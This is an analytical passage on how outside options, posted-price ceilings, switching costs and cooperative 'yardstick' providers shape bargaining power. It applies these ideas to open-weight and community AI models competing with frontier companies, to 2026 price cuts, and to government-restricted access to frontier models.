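Economists used to treat outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested whether this was right in *An outside option experiment* (1989). Pairs of subjects took turns proposing how to split a sum of money. A subject who received a proposal could accept it, reject it and keep bargaining, or leave for a fixed payment.

The conventional method predicted that even a modest exit payment would improve a subject's deal. An analysis of the players' best strategies instead predicted that the payment would make no difference unless the subject would do better by leaving. The strategic prediction performed well against the conventional one.

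Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, repeated the experiment in Oslo in 2021 and 2022 with more extreme exit payments. They recruited 264 students for this and a related experiment. Each pair divided 80 units, each player had an exit payment of 20 or 60, and all the amounts shrank by 10% after every round. If one player left, the other got nothing. When both players had exit payments of 20, the one responding to the final offer received 47% to 48% of the sum on average, compared with the 47% that theory predicts for a responder who cannot exit. Responders with exit payments of 60 received 70% to 75%, close to the 75% they could have had by leaving.

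Brekke and colleagues conclude that only exits good enough to use affect the split. Their experiment distinguishes the two theories less well, because both often predict the same result with these payments. For example, under either formula, a responder with 60 who faces a proposer with 20 should get 60.

In a bargaining experiment, responders with an exit payment of 20 who faced proposers with an exit payment of 60 should in theory have received about a quarter of the sum, but they received 42% to 52%. Many people also left when theory predicted an agreement. Responders took their exit payments in 26% of matches when the experimenters had assigned the payments at random, and in 41% when the players had earned them in a decoding task. A seller who dismisses a customer's threat to leave as empty may therefore lose the customer.

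Other experiments test fallback payments that people receive if they fail to agree before a deadline. Under Nash's formula, each extra unit of fallback should improve a bargainer's deal by half a unit. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, found that most bargainers gain less than this. In some pairs, both people made a single demand at the same time, while in others they exchanged proposals freely until time ran out. The full predicted effect appeared only in the free exchanges, and only when one person's fallback was worth more than half of the total, so that an equal split would have cost that person money. When an equal split was acceptable to both sides, bargainers were strongly drawn to it.

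Navarro and Veszteg found a similar pattern among 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all of them students. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could message each other freely. The most common agreement gave both people equal earnings, but on average the results were closest to a rule called "deal-me-out". Under this rule, the pair splits equally unless one person's fallback is worth more than half, in which case that person gets exactly the fallback's value. Nash's solution predicted the results poorly. In one round the fallbacks were 90 and 30 hens. Nash's solution would give the stronger person 105 and deal-me-out would give 90, yet in about a fifth of the agreements someone accepted less than their fallback.

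These experiments suggest that 70 is optimistic for the hospital with a community model worth 40, even if it can use the model during talks. If the hospital captured only half of the predicted gain, it would get 60. None of the experiments let people draw an income from their alternative during the talks, so the figure of 70 rests mainly on theory. Students sharing small sums may also care more about equality than a software company's sales department does.

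The theory of exits is not fully settled either. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. The outside option principle holds in their model when the players' strategies depend only on the current state of the bargaining. If strategies can also depend on earlier events, a patient seller might get anything from half to all of the higher buyer's value. A second buyer could then be worth more to the seller than the principle suggests. A community model offered on fixed terms is a different case, because nobody on the community's side is bargaining.

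### Posted prices

Most users never negotiate. A small clinic, for example, sees a price list and either pays or doesn't. If the clinic had no alternative, a seller who knew it valued the frontier model at 100 could charge almost 100. The clinic would therefore expect a deal worth close to 0, so nearly any usable alternative would be better. A weak alternative is most helpful to buyers with little bargaining power. Even a hospital that negotiates would benefit from an alternative worth 40 if its bargaining position were so poor that it expected a deal worth only 30.

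The limit on a posted price follows from the buyer's choice. Let the frontier model have value *F* and price *P*, and let the community model have value *C* and price *p*. The buyer chooses the frontier model only if it leaves at least as much after payment, so *F* − *P* must be at least *C* − *p*. Rearranging gives

*P* ≤ *p* + (*F* − *C*).

The frontier provider cannot charge the clinic more than the community price plus the difference in value between the two models. If the frontier model is worth 100 to the clinic, the community model is worth 40, and the community charges 5, the most the frontier provider can charge is 5 + 60 = 65. At a price of 66, the clinic would gain 34 from the frontier model, less than the 35 it would gain from the community model.

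A seller that charges the full 65 leaves the clinic with 35, which equals *C* − *p*. The clinic's protection therefore depends on how good and how cheap the community model is, regardless of the frontier model's value. The seller's income depends on the gap between the two models.

If the values rise to 200 and 60 and the community price stays at 5, the ceiling becomes 145. The clinic keeps 55, which is 20 more than before, but the seller's income rises by 80. If the community model had stayed at 40, the clinic would still keep 35 and the seller could charge 165. A community model can pass the price test while the frontier company grows richer every year and has more to spend on its next model. This matters for the seizure test because the ceiling doesn't stop money and capability from concentrating at the frontier.

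Competition between frontier companies may also push prices well below the ceiling, in which case the community model has no effect on the price. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes such competition. Anthropic took a hard line on discounts for customers who had used up what they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. For those customers, the alternative that mattered was another frontier model.

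Buyers also differ, and a seller that charges them all the same price may choose to lose some of them. Suppose half of the clinics value the frontier model at 60 more than the community model, and the other half value it at only 10 more because they use it just for simple letters. If the community model's price is 5, the seller could charge 65 and keep only the first half, or charge 15 and keep everyone. It earns more than twice as much by charging 65. The clinics with simple needs would then use the community model, and the others would pay the full ceiling price.

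A community model may hold prices down even if few people use it. When the frontier model is priced at or just below the ceiling, buyers choose it, so the community model could have almost no customers and still be the reason the price is 65 rather than 100. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models also don't need market share to set the price.

### Switching costs

These calculations assume that changing models is free. In practice, a clinic has to rewrite its instructions to the model, test the results and retrain its staff. Suppose this costs 20. The community model is then worth 40 − 5 − 20 = 15 to the clinic, and the frontier price can rise to 85. At a switching cost of 35, the ceiling reaches 100 and the community model no longer holds the price down.

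Switching costs can make the option to leave useless in negotiations as well. A community model worth 60 gives a hospital a credible threat to leave a frontier model worth 100. A switching cost of 15 reduces the community model's value to 45, so the hospital goes back to accepting 50.

These costs usually grow with use. A clinic choosing its first model has no habits to change, so sellers have reason to offer a good price at first and raise it later. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains that companies that adapt models for end users gain some experience that applies only to their current supplier's models, which encourages them to stay, but that public resources can make it easier for them to adapt a competitor's model. Open-weight models come with many such resources, including more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026.

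In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in an open letter that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. Some of its signatories sell services based on open models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound for lock-in that comes from the model itself, but open weights do less about lock-in that comes from a hospital's other software or its staff's habits. A hospital can reduce that by keeping its instructions and test cases in a form that works with several models, and by regularly running some of its work on the community model.

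### Negotiating alone or together

Whether a buyer is in the position of the hospital or the clinic depends largely on its size. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that large companies commit to spending millions of dollars a year with Anthropic or OpenAI in return for discounts. When they reach the usage limit in an Anthropic contract, they have to negotiate a new agreement or pay higher prices. Those companies bargain, and they can prepare an alternative before they reach the limit.

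AT&T, a large customer, can use an alternative without breaking off relations with its AI suppliers. According to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*, it plans to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat by using more open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The plan reduces how much AT&T buys, but it does not show that AT&T pays less per request. Still, a company that already runs both kinds of model can move more work to the open one during a dispute, so its alternative is a disagreement payoff and not just an exit. Although Nemotron comes from a chip company, a community-owned model of the same quality would have the same effect on the bargain.

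A small buyer bargaining alone usually does worse than the equal split suggests. Muthoo notes that poorer parties tend to be more impatient and that impatient parties get less. Small hospitals could negotiate one contract together and share a community model as a fallback. The seller would then risk losing all of them at once, and the hospitals could wait longer.

A group can also make a threat that a seller would not believe from one hospital. Muthoo quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's account of union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks. Management then knows that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for too little. The directors of a hospital cooperative could do something similar by promising their members a payoff of at least 60 from a frontier model worth 100. A single hospital with an exit worth 40 would back down from that demand and take 50.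 If the directors would lose their seats by backing down, the seller has reason to believe them and would do better to accept 40 than to lose the sale.

Member ownership could strengthen the hospitals' bargaining position here, since directors who answer to voters have more to lose by giving in. But if the seller has publicly committed just as firmly to giving no discounts, the talks may fail, leaving the hospitals with a model worth 40 instead of a deal worth 50.

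### Paying for an alternative that is seldom used

Someone has to pay to keep the community model running, even if its main use is to get better deals on something else. Economists have long regarded such spending as partly wasteful. *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior* (Morita and Servátka, 2018) retells the classic example of a publisher that keeps its own standby printing presses to strengthen its position against a printing company. The presses may save the publisher money, but they don't increase the number of books.

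Morita and Servátka tested this in an experiment where a buyer and a seller bargained over a gain of 100. The seller could first pay 10 for an alternative worth 25, 35 or 65, depending on the version. The buyer then made one offer, which the seller could accept or refuse. A purely selfish buyer would offer nothing to a seller without an alternative, and exactly the alternative's value to a seller who had one. The seller would therefore always gain by investing, even though the investment produced nothing.

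The buyers were more generous than that. Many offered more than the exit was worth, though the extra amount shrank as the exit became more valuable. Buyers also offered more to sellers who had passed up an exit worth 65 than to those who had passed up a smaller one. In a follow-up experiment, Morita and Servátka found signs that buyers saw the investment as opportunistic when the exit was worth 65, but not when it was worth 25 or 35. A person who prepares to leave may therefore lose part of the gain because the other side feels less goodwill. Morita and Servátka suggest that this effect could be weaker between managers acting for large firms.

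If the hospital can use the community model during talks, the model improves its deal by 20, so the hospital should pay up to 20 to keep the model ready. If the hospital can use the model only by abandoning the talks, as an exit worth 40, the model doesn't improve the deal, and any money spent on it for bargaining is wasted. The hospital might still want it as insurance against losing access to the frontier model. A standby service that costs 30 is too expensive for one hospital that would gain 20, but five hospitals could run it for 6 each if one installation can serve them all.

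Posted prices create a harder funding problem, because every buyer benefits from a ceiling whether or not it has paid for the community model. If a thousand clinics each save 35, the model is worth 35,000 to them together, but each clinic would prefer the others to pay. Usage fees cannot sustain the model either, because a frontier company that prices just below the ceiling takes nearly all the customers. The community project then loses its income just when it is doing the most good, and if it closes, the frontier company can raise its price. Membership dues or taxes avoid this problem if members or voters are willing to keep paying for a service few of them use.

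The community does not need a new model every year to keep the ceiling in place. Downloaded weights do not wear out, so a clinic can keep getting a value of 40 from an old model as long as its needs stay the same and someone pays for the machines, security updates and technical staff. Stopping the frontier company's income from growing would cost far more, because the community would have to improve its own model as fast as frontier models advance.

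## Whether a minority provider disciplines dominant firms

A free community model can in theory cap what a frontier company charges, even if hardly anyone uses it. Americans argued over the same idea in the first half of the twentieth century, when farmers distrusted the companies that handled their crops and many households distrusted the companies that sold them electricity. Economists have since estimated how public and member-owned providers affected electricity and milk prices, and there is now evidence from AI markets too.

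### Nourse and Sapiro

Edwin Nourse, an American promoter of farmers' cooperatives, gave the yardstick idea its best-known form in a 1945 lecture. *An Interpretation of the Competitive Yardstick Model Using Critical Discourse Analysis* (Hogeland, 2007) reprints the central passages. Nourse wanted a cooperative to serve as a "pilot plant" and a "yardstick". It should aim "to see that [other businesses] are kept truly competitive", not to replace them.

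In his account, farmers go into processing, distribution or credit when the existing service is poor or too expensive. They build an organisation large enough to be efficient, and it demonstrates a better method or breaks a monopoly's control of a bottleneck. After that, it should keep only stand-by capacity, to protect farmers if the commercial firms return to their old practices. In some cases it should close altogether.

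Aaron Sapiro, a lawyer who promoted fruit and vegetable cooperatives in the same period, wanted them to have market power. Nourse disliked this and described it as a plan for the producers of each commodity to form a cartel and bargain with a "big stick". The US Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 was compatible with Sapiro's plan because it allowed farm cooperatives to become dominant.

Nourse's view implies that a small or even idle provider can discipline an industry as long as it could expand, while Sapiro's implies that farmers gain little until their cooperative controls much of the market.

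Later experience gives some support to both views. Nourse feared that a large cooperative would treat farmers as the monopolies had. Hogeland points out that Farmland Industries, the largest American cooperative, went bankrupt in 2002 partly because it had expanded too far. But she also cites Joseph Coffey, who questioned in 1992 whether Nourse's model was still relevant, because cooperatives had failed to keep up with investor-owned companies in meatpacking, seed and grain marketing.

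Hanisch, Rommel and Müller's *The Cooperative Yardstick Revisited* recounts the economist Ronald Cotterill's explanation of how a yardstick could work. A cooperative's members own it and have no outside shareholders to satisfy, so they refuse to pay more than its average costs. Its price becomes public knowledge, and other firms' customers can see when they are paying too much. Those firms then have to move their prices closer to the cooperative's or risk losing business. One efficient cooperative is enough to publicize the price, but cooperatives can take business from other firms only if they have room to serve more people. Cotterill also expected prices to move closer to cost as cooperatives' market share grew, which is nearer to Sapiro's position.

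### Public power as a birch rod

In the early 1930s, state commissions were supposed to keep American electricity rates reasonable. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then governor of New York and a presidential candidate, thought many of them had failed. Roosevelt (1932), in *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon*, said utility companies had often chosen the commissioners. He also cited federal findings that the main companies had overstated their capital by $520 million, on which customers had to pay a return.

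Roosevelt proposed that any community unhappy with its utility's service or rates should have the right to set up its own utility after a referendum. He called this right a "birch rod" in the cupboard, for use only when scolding had failed. He did not want the government to run every utility, and he expected most communities never to need this right, because a company that knew its customers could replace it would usually treat them well.

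He also wanted the federal government to develop four large power sites, on the St Lawrence and Columbia rivers and at Muscle Shoals and Boulder Dam. They would be "a national yardstick to prevent extortion against the public". Unlike the birch rod, which was a threat of entry, the dams would be working plants whose costs anyone could compare with a private company's. Boulder Dam was to sell power at a price that repaid the government's investment over fifty years with 4% interest.

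Emmons (1997), in *Implications Of Ownership, Regulation, And Market Structure For Performance*, compared American electric utilities serving cities of at least 50,000 people in 1930 and 1942, before and after the main New Deal reforms. He treated their differences in ownership, regulation and competition as a natural experiment. Because price affects how much electricity people use, and use affects what it costs to supply, he estimated supply and demand together. He found that regulation, public ownership and competition all helped reduce prices.

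In an earlier article, *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, Emmons (1993) examined Roosevelt's policy as a whole. The policy exposed private utilities to several forms of direct and indirect competition, and Emmons concluded that this worked better than the traditional method of regulating each utility as a natural monopoly.

These results support Roosevelt's policy more clearly than they support the yardstick effect. People in a city with a public utility buy from that utility, so their low rates are not evidence that private companies elsewhere charged less because of it. The finding on competition is more relevant. But federal dams, new regulation and new public systems all arrived within a few years, so it is hard to say how much a limited public rival would have achieved on its own.

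### Milk prices in the European Union

Hanisch and colleagues tested the yardstick effect more directly. Dairy cooperatives buy milk from farmers, so if they discipline other dairies, farmers should receive higher prices where cooperatives are stronger. They compared national milk prices across the European Union from 2000 to 2010 with the cooperatives' share of each country's dairy turnover. They allowed for national income and, in some versions, for trade and the price of maize, which farmers use as feed.

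Each additional percentage point of cooperative market share was associated with a milk price 2.5 to 4.4 euro cents higher per 100 kg. Hanisch and colleagues applied the lowest estimate to Germany, where cooperatives had about two thirds of the market, and calculated an effect of €1.66 per 100 kg, or about 6.7% of an assumed price of €25. With the highest estimate, the effect would be nearly 12%.

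The evidence for these figures is weak. The standard error of the 2.5-cent estimate is 3.45 cents, so the data are compatible with no effect. Some simpler versions of the model gave statistically significant results of around 4 cents, but they treated repeated observations of the same country as independent. Hanisch and colleagues also had market shares only for 2010 and assumed they had been stable, so despite having eleven years of prices, they were in effect comparing 15 to 23 countries. As they acknowledge, countries with strong cooperatives may also have laws or customs that raise milk prices.

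Their related work on individual dairies fits the theory better. In some regions, cooperative members received slightly less for their milk than other farmers, because competing dairies had to pay extra to attract suppliers. A yardstick effect would produce this pattern, but it also means that the members who funded the cooperative gained less from it than farmers outside it.

Hanisch and colleagues concluded that cooperatives improve prices most when they hold a substantial part of the market, which is closer to Sapiro's view than to Nourse's. But they shared one of Nourse's worries, noting concern that the largest cooperatives, such as Arla and FrieslandCampina, were coming under professional managers whose interests might differ from the farmers'.

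### What carries over to AI

Dairy cooperatives were hardly a minority provider, with about 57% of the EU's dairy turnover, though national shares ranged from 10% in Bulgaria to almost 100% in Sweden. If the lowest estimate for milk scaled in proportion to market share, a provider with 4% of a market would change a €25 price by ten cents, or 0.4%. Nobody knows whether the effect is proportional at such small shares, but the milk study gives little reason to expect much from a very small provider.

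Market share may matter less in AI, however, because any company with suitable computers can offer an open-weight model to new customers, while a dairy with full tanks cannot take another farmer's milk. If a frontier company raised its price, a model with few users today could soon gain many, provided enough compute was available. This is close to the situation Nourse had in mind, in which idle capacity is ready for use.

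A more serious difference is that AI models vary in quality, while milk and electricity are nearly identical whoever supplies them. A private power company therefore has difficulty justifying a higher price than a public one, but a frontier AI company can charge extra for whatever its model does better. The worse the alternative model, the less its price helps in judging whether the frontier company is overcharging.

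### Why people pay for closed models

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. They collected each model's daily use and price from May to September 2025 and matched these to its benchmark scores. They counted any model with public weights as open. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and its customers can switch models unusually easily, so they expected their data, if anything, to overstate the use of open models.

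Closed models still processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, though they cost about six times as much as open models. The quality gap was much smaller, with the open models that people used scoring about 90% as high as the closed ones on the GPQA science questions.

In some cases the open model scored higher and cost less. A large Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of $2, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. After allowing for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. They also calculated that average prices would fall by about 70% if everyone using a closed model switched to a cheaper, higher-scoring open one wherever one existed. That would have saved customers across the market an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025.

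That figure probably overstates the waste, because it is calculated as if switching were free and benchmarks captured everything customers care about. Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons for staying with a closed model, including safety, legal accountability and the need to rework instructions written for one model. Some customers may also stay because of mistaken beliefs. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept requests to a Chinese model running on the organisation's own machines.

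Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models disappeared, their current users would pay a total of $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year for the cheapest closed models of at least equal quality. The increase is fairly small because some closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, are also cheap. But they held closed models' prices fixed, so the estimate leaves out any yardstick effect. Without open rivals, Google might charge more for Flash Lite.

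Competition holds down the price of open models. At the time of the study, sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Nagle and Yue thought cheap open models probably also held down the prices of closed ones, but they did not measure this. Prices within each family of models hardly changed during the study, so the gap between open and closed prices persisted. But the study covered only five months, and AI companies often change prices only when they release a new model.

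### Usage and spending in 2026

Open-weight models became much more popular in 2026, but estimates of their share range from about a fifth of use to more than two thirds. Some of the best data come from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from other companies' software to AI models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reported that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) put the share at 36% in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported a record of 62% on one day in August. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) gave a weekly figure of 69.1% for OpenRouter. Mozilla put open models at about a third of real-world use.

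| Source | Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Share of revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% |
| Vercel | Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Constellation Research | Vercel, 22 August 2026 | 62% | not reported |
| Tunguz | OpenRouter, one week in mid-2026 | 69% | not reported |
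| Mozilla | Several sources, 2026 report | about a third | 4% |

Timing explains part of the range, since the share on Vercel more than tripled between April and July. The services also have different customers. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models from day to day, while Vercel mostly carries requests from finished applications. Neither covers consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, large companies' direct contracts or models that people run on their own machines.

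The sources also count different models. Vercel's monthly shares include only four open-weight developers that run their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They omit models such as Qwen and Gemma, so they understate the open-weight total. Tunguz counts only the models that OpenRouter lists by name and warns that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy.

Mozilla's figures are probably not independent evidence. Its report draws on OpenRouter data and on the Linux Foundation, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report*. Nagle is affiliated with that foundation. According to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the same Mozilla report puts open models at 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, almost exactly what Nagle and Yue found for 2025. The larger figure of a third may come from newer data.

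In every source that reports both, open models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. A token counts the same whatever its price, so a company that sends its simplest work to DeepSeek can greatly change the token figures while its spending hardly changes. The spending figures are more useful for judging power over prices, although Vercel calculates its figures from list prices and so misses any discounts.

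### Whether good enough is enough

The software developer Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, thinks that open models restrain prices simply because customers could switch to them. If the leading companies raised prices fivefold overnight, he argues, a huge number of people would move to open models, especially for undemanding work. He borrows loosely from the theory of contestable markets, in which even a monopolist behaves competitively if customers have a cheap and credible alternative. He calls open weights a floor, meaning a minimum level of competition, which limits what sellers can charge.

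Alderson admits the theory fits imperfectly, because it assumes a new competitor can enter and leave without losing much money. Training a leading model is very expensive, and the developer cannot get that money back if the model fails. The theory suits hosting better. A company that already has the machines can start offering an open-weight model without paying to train it, and stop if the business is unprofitable.

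Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in early 2026 that people who depend on AI for complex work will keep paying for the best model instead of settling for one that is good enough. His main example is coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision. He said he would pay $2,000 a month for the existing tools. He expects a few closed companies to dominate this part of the market, while open models spread through cheaper and more specialised uses at commodity prices.

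The two views are compatible, as Alderson's comparison with medicines shows. He says that when a cheap generic version of a drug appears, the original manufacturer cuts its price and concentrates on newer drugs without generic equivalents. AI companies could similarly lose pricing power over last year's abilities while keeping it over this year's.

Vercel's figures for the summer of 2026 fit that description. In July, Anthropic processed 30% of the tokens but received 65% of the spending, and its average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of all other developers. Part of the rise came from Claude Fable 5, an expensive model that returned to the service that month. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the money. Changing models on Vercel takes one line of code, so technical lock-in can't explain much of this. Tunguz (2025) described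 a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where large price differences shifted only some of the demand and companies with closed models kept their pricing power in critical work.

Customers saved money by switching models. The average price per token on Vercel fell by 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. Among teams with substantial use in both months, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix. In June, closed frontier models became about 12% more expensive per token while open models gained share. So open models lowered some customers' bills that summer, but there was no sign that the dominant companies were charging less on average.

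Open models also began to compete for some more valuable work. Their share of spending more than doubled in July, almost entirely because of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Vercel's customers used for long, complicated tasks. The two cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. The four largest frontier companies' combined share of spending fell to 89%, after seven months at 93% or more. Google accounted for most of that fall.

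### What caused the price cuts of 2026

Closed companies cut their own prices sharply soon afterwards. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes. The table gives each model's price per million input tokens, followed by its price per million output tokens.

| Model line | Price in June or July | Price at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna, small | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
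| OpenAI Sol, larger | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 |
| Anthropic Opus, large | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| Anthropic Fable, largest | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |

The strongest evidence of pressure from open models is OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of Luna on 30 July. Alongside the cut, OpenAI published a chart comparing Luna's quality and cost per task with those of other models. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to each other, but doubts that their rivalry alone would produce such a large cut.

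However, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing intensely. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on 22 September they released cheaper versions of flagship models within hours of each other. *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) said that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic and that both had to convince investors before their planned stock-market listings. These pressures would have existed without DeepSeek.

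Lower costs also played a part. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 was cheaper because it took less compute to run than Opus 5. Such savings would let even a company without competitors cut its price, though it could also keep more of the savings as profit than a company with competitors could.

Economists could separate these causes by comparing closed models that have a close open rival with closed models that don't, before and after the release of a strong open model. The 2026 cuts allow a rough version of this comparison. Luna competed most directly with cheap open models and had the largest cut, while Fable's basic prices did not change. This pattern is consistent with open models holding down prices at the cheap end of the market. But the cost of running small models may also have fallen faster than the cost of running large ones, and the closed companies may have competed harder for customers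 with simple needs.

Fable also became cheaper in a way that is not reflected in its basic prices. A coding agent repeatedly rereads the earlier part of a conversation, which the provider stores and bills at a reduced rate. Anthropic cut that rate by 75% on 1 September, and Woolf estimates that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. If so, buyers of the best models also gained a great deal, and open models are a less obvious explanation for that gain than lower costs and rivalry among the leading firms.

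The price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 fell fiftyfold in three years, from $20 to $0.40. According to Carey's *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla attributes this fall largely to open-weight releases. Mozilla is too confident in this, since chips and software also improved and closed companies competed with one another throughout. Business speakers quoted in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI.

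Open models probably caused a substantial part of the price cuts on cheap models, given the size and timing of Luna's, and a smaller part of the cuts on top models. Nobody has measured either effect. The leading companies kept growing despite the cuts. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Patience, though growth was slower than in the previous quarter.

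### What community ownership would add

The discipline measurable so far comes from companies' open-weight models. None of this evidence shows a community-owned model disciplining a dominant firm. Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model in their data, open or closed, came from a company. The four open-weight developers that Vercel counts are companies too.

A community model two years behind the frontier would struggle to add to the competitive pressure on dominant firms. It would compete mainly for simple work, where OpenAI already charges ten cents per million input tokens, so even a free model would save customers little. Open models began to take a noticeable share of spending only with models such as Kimi K3, which was about three months behind the frontier when it came out.

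Member-owned hosting would not reduce prices much. Cotterill's cooperative charges its members no more than average cost, but when sixteen companies offer the same open-weight model, competition already pushes the price towards the cost of running it. That price doesn't cover training the next model, and Mozilla complains that little of the value of open models returns to the people who make them. Taxes or membership dues could also pay for training.

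Community ownership could make the supply of open models more reliable, since companies can stop releasing weights or tighten their terms. Alderson cites Kimi K2.6, whose licence requires very large users to display the model's name in their products. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of a large model three days after releasing a stronger closed one. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either model. Unlike a community with nothing to sell at the frontier, a company in that position has a reason to keep its free model worse than the one it hopes to sell.

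A cooperative could also make existing open models easier to use. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, blamed the gap on missing tools and support. A cooperative of hospitals could run a company's open-weight model for its members, test each new version on medical paperwork and take legal responsibility for the service. The hospitals would not need to train a model. The service would be a pilot plant in Nourse's sense, since other providers could copy whatever worked.

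The same cooperative could publish its running costs. OpenRouter prices already give a rough idea of what open models cost to run, but they don't include support or legal responsibility, which may be part of what frontier companies charge for. With the cooperative's full accounts, buyers could see how much of a higher price those services could justify. Boulder Dam's price was supposed to give electricity buyers a similar benchmark.

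Training a community model as a reserve in case companies stop releasing weights is harder to justify on price alone. Hosts could keep offering the last good company model, so a community model would have to be better than that one to lower prices. Suppose the last company model was four months behind the frontier when it came out and community models stayed 24 months behind. The community would need 20 months to catch up with that model. It could catch up sooner by training the company's model further, if the licence allowed it.

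## When access to frontier AI is refused or restricted

A company that overcharges still wants to sell, so its customers can push the price down by threatening to leave. This threat does not work on a company that has decided not to sell, or on a government that forbids the sale. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, no customer could have kept access by threatening to buy elsewhere, because the lost business was Anthropic's and not the department's.

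Whoever controls a frontier model can refuse access to it, delay access, degrade the service or attach conditions. A community model that trails the frontier can't prevent this, but it can reduce the harm. A hospital that values a frontier model at 100 units a year loses all 100 if it is cut off, but only 60 if it can fall back on a community model worth 40. Under the outside option principle, a fallback worse than the current deal doesn't win the hospital better terms, but it still reduces the loss when that deal is no longer available.

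### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic refused most people access to Claude Mythos Preview from the start. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In April Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and said it did not plan to offer the model to everyone.

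Anthropic announced about 150 more places in June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a local clinic or small cooperative would affect far fewer. Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools, about a thousand times as many as had them.

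A clinic without access to Mythos could still use older models for letters, records and routine programming, and it benefited when Glasswing partners repaired software it used. But it could not search its own systems for flaws as thoroughly as a partner could, and in April no model behind the frontier matched Mythos at finding them.

Anyone willing to use a company's open-weight model had a fairly short wait. Anthropic had expected many rivals to reach the same class within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities after about five. In October Anthropic also let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. A clinic relying on a community model 24 months behind would wait until April 2028 for similar abilities, and attackers would probably have them long before then.

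### The suspension of Fable 5

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models it would cover. Developers could then volunteer to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

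Ten days later the government used its existing export-control powers instead. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter barring every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights. Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards, had been on sale for three days. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

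In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel treats the order and the suspension as parts of one shift, in which a small circle of officials was starting to decide who could use frontier models, under criteria that outsiders could not see. She accepts that governments may need to test models. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access, but under published law. The Center for American Progress (2026) reported that the Trump administration finalised its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

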